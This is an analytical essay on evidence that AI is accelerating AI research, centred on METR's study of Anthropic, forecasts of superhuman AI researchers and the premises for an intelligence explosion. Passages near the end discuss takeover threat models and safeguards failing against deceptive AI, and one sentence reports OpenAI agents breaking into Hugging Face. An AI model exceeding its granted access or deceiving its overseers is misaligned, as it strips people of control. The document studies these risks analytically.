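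An error in the baseline could also hide some acceleration. The policy's baseline is the progress that would have occurred without significant help from AI, but AI was already giving some help in 2025. The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast assumed that this help sped up progress by a factor of about 1.1 that year. If the effect was the same throughout METR's baseline period, the present pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, times what it would have been without AI, which would put the estimate above the threshold.

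The scale of the index matters even more. Like Nguyen and Fithian's exam method, the index estimates ability and difficulty from which models succeed at which tasks. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that the previous one failed. How much better the new model is depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones the previous model could do. The record of passes and failures can be the same whether they are slightly harder or much harder, so the analyst has to assume something about how task difficulty is distributed.

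Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is far more than the threshold requires. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out much of the possible error. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks, so the result depends more on each task the best models still fail.

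The acceleration, whatever its size, may not apply to everything AI does. Epoch AI found strong evidence of it on three of its four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. All three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. It had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change, but the result is still a reason not to assume the acceleration is general.

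METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the connection to broader real-world ability uncertain. This limits the milestone's use in judging the risk of AI taking power, because the argument for that risk depends on abilities such as strategy and persuasion, which few benchmarks measure. The limitation matters less for the explosion argument, since AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics. But choosing what to research is poorly specified work, and nobody has shown that AI is getting better at it twice as fast.

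### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast overall, which is within METR's interval but above its estimate.

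Anthropic may still have met its threshold, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Under a stricter reading, in which AI must cause the whole doubling, 1.7 is too low.

Even 1.7 may be too high as an average for the year. METR's 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, while the 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident the 2025 speedup had come mainly from other causes, though AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

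*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. In interviews, Anthropic's employees did not agree on what had caused it. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR is not public.

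The interviews suggest how AI could speed up progress while people still do much of the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI has greatly accelerated research before automating it, which METR warned in May could happen.

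### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling sounds modest beside the labour uplift that some researchers report, meaning the factor by which AI multiplies their useful work. But overall progress also depends on things that faster researchers cannot change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from doubled progress and concluded that AI might be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

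1. Progress in effective compute comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI adds only to the researchers' work. In the usual formula, output is then the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. To multiply output by 2 to 3, labour has to rise by the square of that, 4 to 9 times.
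3. Good ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so the amount of work has to keep growing faster just to maintain the new pace. The human workforce is growing at much the same rate as before, so AI has to make up the difference. After several months, Cotra thinks, the required uplift might be about 10.

The first step depends on the share of growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, that comes from algorithms. If that share is s, algorithms have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total growth rate, which is three times as fast when they contribute half. In Thomas Kwa's model, software multiplies effective compute by 5 each year and hardware multiplies it by 2.6, so s is about 0.63 and algorithms have to improve about 2.6 times as fast. Squaring that speedup gives a labour uplift of about 6.7, in the middle of Cotra's range for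 the second step.

The estimate is sensitive to the amount of acceleration. The next table applies the first two steps to several of METR's results, using Kwa's growth rates and attributing 80% of the excess to AI. Cotra's third step would raise every uplift.

| Overall acceleration | AI's part | Improvement in algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.08 | 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 |
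| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.1 times | 4.6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.52 | 3.4 times | 12 |

The result also depends on weighting labour and computing power equally. The main estimate would imply an uplift of about 3 if labour counted for 70% instead of half, and about 13 if it counted for 30%. In the extreme case where every experiment needs a fixed amount of hardware and researchers cannot design more efficient experiments, no uplift would be large enough. Researchers disagree about such assumptions. Kwa published a separate model of the uplift at Anthropic with a note that others at METR disagreed with it.

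Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain but finds it encouraging that Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12. That support is weak because the 12 came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on the company's messaging system. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions badly. Taken literally, an uplift of 12 would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. METR measured less than that, so either ideas have become harder to find or the employees are overestimating the uplift.

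A tenfold uplift would also help more than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for each day outside. Each researcher can think, read and write ten times as much, building directly on their own earlier work. A team of ten has to divide the work and explain it to one another, so Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Experiments still run at normal speed outside the bubble, so a tenfold uplift might only double overall progress.

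If Cotra is roughly right, AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers far more than most outside forecasters had assumed. Several of those forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't confirm that it did.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

In the two weeks after it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to announcing that it had met its threshold. These were the main statements in 2026:

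| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publicly reports an acceleration of less than 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic says this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
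| 6 November | Cotra writes that Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

Anthropic's 2 November warning was about the next generation of models. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for coming models, and had not found that any current model crossed the threshold. Cotra instead asked whether the whole company's progress had doubled over the past year and whether AI was plausibly the reason. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled and guessed that there was an 80% chance AI was the cause, so Cotra counted both conditions as met.

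The wording of the policy favours Cotra. It refers to the pace of improvement across models, so it doesn't depend on whether one particular model crosses the threshold. It also applies when Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling, so expecting one from its next models would meet the condition even if those models don't exist yet. Anthropic could reply that on 2 November it thought a doubling possible but did not yet expect it.

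Eight days later, in a filing of 10 November quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is compatible with the cautious statement about Mythos 5.2 the day before. Anthropic and Cotra reached the same answer for different reasons, since Cotra relied on progress that METR had measured.

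In the summer, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed what METR called an early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic's public report in August was more confident than the private version that METR read. The public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that figures for one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative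 than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "roughly two" would have made readers think that Anthropic was about to reach its threshold.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the data, and decides both when it has crossed the threshold and what others may publish about the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The second argument has some merit, because publishing methods for faster research could spread the acceleration that the policy is meant to manage. But it doesn't explain why a regulator or a second outside team could not see the details in confidence.

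A determination based on expectations is particularly hard for outsiders to assess. METR could examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data, but there were things it could not describe, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. It risks legal trouble if it hides a known danger from investors, but IT之家 notes that sceptics see a prospectus as partly an advertisement, where being close to self-improving AI makes a company look like a good investment. Neither incentive means that the determination is wrong.

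A company still has good reason to count expected acceleration toward the milestone, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the company has done the faster research and trained the resulting models. If safeguards take months to prepare, a company that waits for a clear trend will start too late. But nobody can check a decision based on expectations when the company makes it, and the company can announce that it has reached the milestone without saying what would prove it mistaken. Anthropic could publish the acceleration it expects by a given date, together with the index and baseline it will use, without revealing how it plans to get there.

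Anthropic has published none of these yet. In the November filing, it said it was still assessing the data and considering what meeting the threshold implied, and that further reports would follow. It also told investors on 2 November it was considering revising its policy to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, the July version was still in force. Zinner found no indication in the filing of which future models Anthropic had in mind, or of how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

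## What must still be true for automated research to be dangerous

Suppose forecasters agreed on one definition of automated AI research, and a company then met it. That alone would not make a catastrophe likely. AI might help attackers or seek power without automated research, but the argument that runs through automated research needs five further premises:

1. Automating research makes AI progress faster.
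2. The faster progress sustains itself, because each better AI speeds up research again.
3. This produces AI far beyond human experts in fields other than AI research.
4. Those abilities bring power over people.
5. Safeguards fail.

### Whether automation speeds up progress

How much doubt remains about fast progress depends on the definition of automated research. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace the world's best research team, and a company could run many copies of it, so slow progress would be surprising. AI that does 99% of research tasks is a much weaker reason to expect fast progress, because the other 1% may limit the overall pace.

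Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects that kind of delay. Commenting in September 2026 on Anthropic's figures for automated work, he predicted that AI would take over any task people understand well enough to specify, and that people would keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He cited software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, new versions come out only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will converge on similar ideas, so that each gets more done while the field slows down.

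The best evidence against him is METR's estimate that AI has already greatly sped up progress at Anthropic, while people still do much of the work. But how much of that speedup is due to AI is disputed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to keep the models, which on the same assumptions implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, that would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster.

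Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger. One reason to think so is that researchers in the survey compared the best models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Full automation would probably speed up progress, but by how much is far less certain.

### A loop with three stages

A company could get faster progress once and then continue at the new pace. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even if the company gets no more hardware. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought divides this loop into three stages:

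1. Better AI provides more research labour. The company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, or each one does better work.
2. More labour provides more effective research effort. How much more depends on whether there are enough chips to test the extra ideas.
3. More effort produces better AI. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement usually takes more effort than the last.

Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement raises research effort by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In both, AI does all the research and the first improvement takes a year.

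| | Plenty of chips for experiments | Too few chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Each improvement multiplies labour by | 2 | 2 |
| This multiplies effective effort by | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| The next improvement needs more effort, by a factor of | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| So the next improvement takes | 1.2 / 1.6 = 75% as long | 1.2 / 1.1 = 109% as long |
| Months for the first five improvements | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 12, 13.1, 14.3, 15.6, 17.0 |
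| Total | 37 months | 72 months |

AI keeps improving even with too few chips, but each step takes longer than the last. With plenty of chips, each step takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 48 months. That is impossible, so something would have to end the acceleration, but we can't tell when from this condition.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express the condition as a single number, the returns to software research, which must be greater than one. This roughly means that doubling the total research effort must make the software more than twice as good.

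Whether research speeds up or slows down can depend on small differences in how much extra labour adds to research effort and how much effort the next improvement needs. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate of labour uplift, doubling the labour multiplies effort by √2, or about 1.41. The next improvement then takes 85% as long as the last if it needs 1.2 times the effort, but 106% as long if it needs 1.5 times. Nobody has measured either quantity precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

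### What METR's evidence adds

Davidson thinks METR's study of Anthropic strengthens all three stages, though not equally:

- Better AI provides much more labour than he had thought, since a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large increase in the work AI could do.
- More labour increases effective effort somewhat more than he had thought. Progress roughly doubled although, on his reading, only labour had sped up and the growth of computing power had not. This counts against the view of some economists that extra labour achieves little unless hardware grows to match.
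- More effort improves AI slightly more than he had thought, because some of the speedup came from advances such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier.

Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the last stage instead, because the same effort must then have achieved more. In a revised version six days later, he stressed that the evidence also makes an explosion more likely, while many people had taken it only as a sign that automation would come sooner. He still thinks an explosion may or may not happen. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better models will speed researchers up more and more, and notes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

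Tadepalli's criticism exposes a weak point in Davidson's reasoning, because METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training models but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to Greenblatt's model, if experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Extra chips could therefore explain part of the acceleration without strengthening any stage of the loop. They would also weaken the evidence that labour can make up for a shortage of hardware.

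### Limits that may appear later

Hardware could soon hold Anthropic back, even if it hasn't so far. Davidson always thought this the most plausible form of the objection, and METR's evidence doesn't exclude it. A laboratory with ten times the labour can choose its experiments more carefully and waste fewer chips, but with a thousand times the labour it may have little waste left to remove. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep drop in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the details.

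Another limit is that some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In an illustration with made-up numbers, this design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. An AI company whose hardware stopped growing would never get the larger benefit.

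So past progress can also make the loop look stronger than it is. If a company compares its algorithms over several years, while its training runs grow enormously, it may credit the algorithms with gains that came partly from scale. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, when scale has changed little, so the error is probably small. He wants companies to publish the data that would show whether it is.

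AI researchers also have to divide the work among themselves. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams that do the same research learn no more than one. His example is a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Likewise, some AI experiments have steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers would need a way to avoid repeating each other's work.

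Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, describes three possible outcomes. If the technology for dividing and combining work improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual argument for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the speed of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

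AI researchers do have advantages over people. They can share code and experimental records instantly, and a new copy needs no training. Each copy might also become more intelligent, which would help even if the company had no use for more copies. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence leaves out a number that nobody has measured. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

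### From AI research to everything else

An AI could be the best AI researcher in the world and still lose a negotiation to an experienced diplomat. The AI Futures Project therefore has another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which sounds easier, since most office jobs don't require the world's leading expert.

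The group thinks SAR will likely arrive in 2027 but gives TED-AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming in both cases that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. It makes sense to forecast the two milestones separately because they require different abilities and because the group's simpler methods can date only SAR. Those methods mostly extend recent trends without accounting for how automation would change them. To forecast reasonably beyond SAR, the group uses its full model, in which automated research speeds up later research.

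Tadepalli objects that this model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so any evidence of faster research also moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI usually dispute that assumption, because they think AI will need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. METR studied only AI research, so its results give them no reason to change their minds.

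The best reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Reasoning models began with high-school mathematics and simple coding. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can't edit his videos, but it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If automated research made as much progress in one year as separates those two models, he thinks the resulting AI would be general in the way humans are.

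A study that Patel commissioned addresses the need for data more directly. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, work that doesn't take an expert in medicine or law. This is good evidence that AI researchers can improve general ability without leaving their own field, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for skills that people rarely write down.

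Automated researchers must also be able to tell what counts as an improvement. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on social media, argued that turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a version of this objection in a model based on the AI Futures Project's. If AI is assumed to get better at judging whether test results carry over to real uses as fast as it gets better at other research judgements, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 in the model. If it is assumed to improve a sixth as fast, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

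Narayanan expects the slow case. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real work inside organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asked what would happen if AI got better at transferring skills from fields where data are easy to collect. This is the key question, and ordinary jobs can provide evidence on it before anyone builds an SAR. If models trained mainly on code and mathematics also become good at jobs they have had little chance to practise, Cotra's possibility looks more likely.

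### Erdil's slower forecast

In November 2026 Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed on more than Patel had expected. They mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

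Erdil mostly doubts that the loop is strong enough. He described an explosion in which AI makes such better use of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He thought the evidence justified at most a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years. His median for full automation is 2040, so he expects most of the remaining work to take much longer than Kokotajlo does. He still predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

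Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He expected that progress would then accelerate, probably by a lot, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. This answers the worry about data from other fields only if each improvement in AI helps a lot with the next, which Erdil doubts. More evidence that AI is getting better at AI research won't settle their disagreement unless it also shows how much each improvement helps.

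### Whether ability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability brings sudden effects by itself. They say economic effects take time because businesses have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to write rules. These changes took decades for electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give an AI. For example, an AI might know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to do the job, because nobody should let it run large experiments on patients.

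The economic part is a weak argument against an explosion inside an AI company, because the company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. The distinction between capability and power is harder to answer, but it depends on an AI having only the access people give it, which was not true of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

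Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, keeping AI out of the wider economy would not be enough to prevent this. But his estimate depends on the explosion as well as on what a superintelligence could do, so it isn't separate support for this premise.

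Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies better to "AGI" than to automated research. They accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might have some abrupt effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) explained why he wasn't very worried about the prospect. Two months later he wrote that people can stay in control as long as the research process needs them at enough points, but that this could change if AI ran the whole process. He considered such a fully closed loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He and the AI Futures Project therefore want to watch for much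 the same event, though they expect very different consequences.

### Whether safeguards fail

Lifland and colleagues believe AI companies are not on track to align an SAR, that is, to make its goals match what people intend. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training one, and perhaps the finished model. A company that wanted to slow down might then face a rival with the same system.

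Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches might do better together. If three each had a 40% chance of working and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be 78%. But their failures are probably related, since an AI good enough at deceiving people might defeat all of them. Part of the hope is that AI will find a solution during an intelligence explosion, but people would then have to trust the AI's safety research before knowing whether they could trust the AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Christiano's overall estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

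There are reasons for more optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid AI that they can't supervise, as they have with earlier systems, and want regulation to strengthen their incentive to do so. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Current models mostly behave well towards people, though one of the main disagreements between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how much this reveals about far more capable models. METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that a company can cross an early warning threshold before its models can cause a catastrophe.

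### What an agreed definition leaves open

Suppose two people accept the same definition of SAR, and both give it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The table shows invented probabilities for the remaining premises, each conditional on everything above it being true.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 90% | 90% |
| The speedup sustains itself | 50% | 90% |
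| AI surpasses experts in other fields | 60% | 90% |
| Its abilities bring power | 60% | 90% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 90% |
| Catastrophe, if SAR arrives | 8% | 59% |
| Catastrophe by this route, before SAR arrives | 5% | 35% |

If SAR then arrived and nobody disputed it, the first person's estimate would rise from 5% to 8% and the second's from 35% to 59%, so they would still disagree by a factor of about seven. From the definition, they would know that they were talking about the same system and that it existed, but not whether the loop was strong, whether the system's abilities extended beyond AI research, or whether anyone could control it.

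Measurements taken before a milestone is reached can be more informative. METR's study of Anthropic changed Davidson's view both of the loop and of when automation would come. But a measurement helps only with the premises it tests, and most of what companies now publish about automated research concerns the first two premises.

The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that don't require progress to keep accelerating. Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and believes that people can't handle that. He doesn't argue the point at length, but he may be right. At three times the speed, the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would have taken one year instead of three. A law that took two years to pass would have to deal with six years of progress at the old speed. Safety researchers would also have a third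 of the time to test each new generation, unless AI sped up their work just as much. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about the chance of an explosion, agree that society needs a workable plan whether or not one happens.

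## How milestone forecasts have fared

By early December 2026, nobody had announced an AI that could replace a company's programmers, let alone its researchers, so it is too early to score most forecasts of those milestones. But forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly, and we can already check some of their smaller predictions, so we can begin to examine whether milestones make forecasts steadier, bring forecasters closer to agreement or make mistakes easier to find.

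### One team's dates

The AI Futures Project has the fullest record because it publishes new dates every few months. The table gives the median dates of its two main forecasters, but the milestone they are forecasting changes twice.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder (SC) | 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
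| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his starting point in a later reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time that his median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. The two dates are compatible because the explosion would come after the coder.

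Kokotajlo's latest forecast is bolder than his first, although it seems to have returned to where it started, because it is about an AI that replaces researchers as well as programmers, which is harder to build. Newspaper readers had little chance of following this. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the team's complaint that papers including the Guardian and the Washington Post had compared the scenario's old most likely year with newer medians, which makes a forecast look as if it has slipped further than it has.

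AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the December 2025 delay at roughly three to five years and attributes it mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research on the way to full automation. Kokotajlo thought his own shift was nearer two years. The delay would have been longer if the team had not replaced the SC milestone with AC, which is easier to reach.

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in April 2026 mostly because of new evidence. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC required. The AI Futures Project lists no such change for Lifland, yet his median moved about as far.

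The causes of the August change are harder to separate. The team added its methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and also agreed to forecast what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would have moved to an earlier date for that reason alone.

These revisions are smaller in years than those in surveys about AGI, where medians move by decades, but they are at least as large relative to the wait. Kokotajlo expected to wait about four years for AC in December 2025, a little over two in April and 15 months in August. The wait shrank by more than 40% in each of these intervals of about four months. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, a 37% drop. The comparison is a little unfair to Kokotajlo, since the median of a large group is naturally steadier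 than one person's view.

A shared definition did not produce much agreement either. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and discuss it constantly, yet their forecasts stayed about two years apart from December to August. Their ranges differed even more. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 80% intervals for AC of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

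### The November 2026 revision

In the reply that gave his starting date, Kokotajlo also wrote that he was eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, to compare with his team's model's predictions. METR's study of Anthropic provided such data in November 2026, and the model did badly. From METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

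Five days after METR's report, the team announced that all the authors now expected an SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given an SAR only a 50% chance before 2029. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team also used its model to reproduce the rough path of *AI 2027*. On that path, a speedup of 1.7 was due around April 2027, about five months later than it happened in reality.

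To get a new date, the team kept only the model's simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026. In the runs the team kept, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027.

The team then added a second condition, that the speedup had been 1.2 in May, which gave later dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is steep, but the speedup grew even faster in most of the runs that had met the first condition.

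Filtering treats the 1.7 as correct. Suppose instead that someone trusted the model's 4% probability of a speedup that large, and thought METR's findings were five times as likely if the speedup was that large than if it wasn't (an invented ratio). The findings would then raise the 4% to only about 17%, or to 45% if the ratio were 20. Going further makes sense only if the model's 4% was badly wrong, which would also cast doubt on the new date, because it comes from runs of the same model.

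In the median filtered run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, a claim people can check now. The evidence is mixed. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. On METR's open-ended tasks, models had failed to design a single useful evaluation.

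The team did not rely on the filtered model alone. It also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further speedup |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 | Automation brings no further speedup |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | A particular level of AI help a year earlier |
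| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can cause an explosion |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own speedup |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because the methods draw heavily on data from one company, and the team used the filtered model to decide which settings were plausible for the first method. Two of the assumptions are cautious, since automation will probably speed up research further. But the assumption about staff reports could make even the latest date too early.

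The authors published quickly because the subject was urgent, and thought the modelling might contain errors, though they considered it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions. They also looked into why the August model was wrong, but called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This caveat matters most because, without knowing which part of the model failed, they can't know whether the part that forecasts the date of SAR is sound.

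The announcement's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", also goes further than the forecasts under it because it refers to a different event. An SAR might not cause an intelligence explosion, and the authors were much less sure that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

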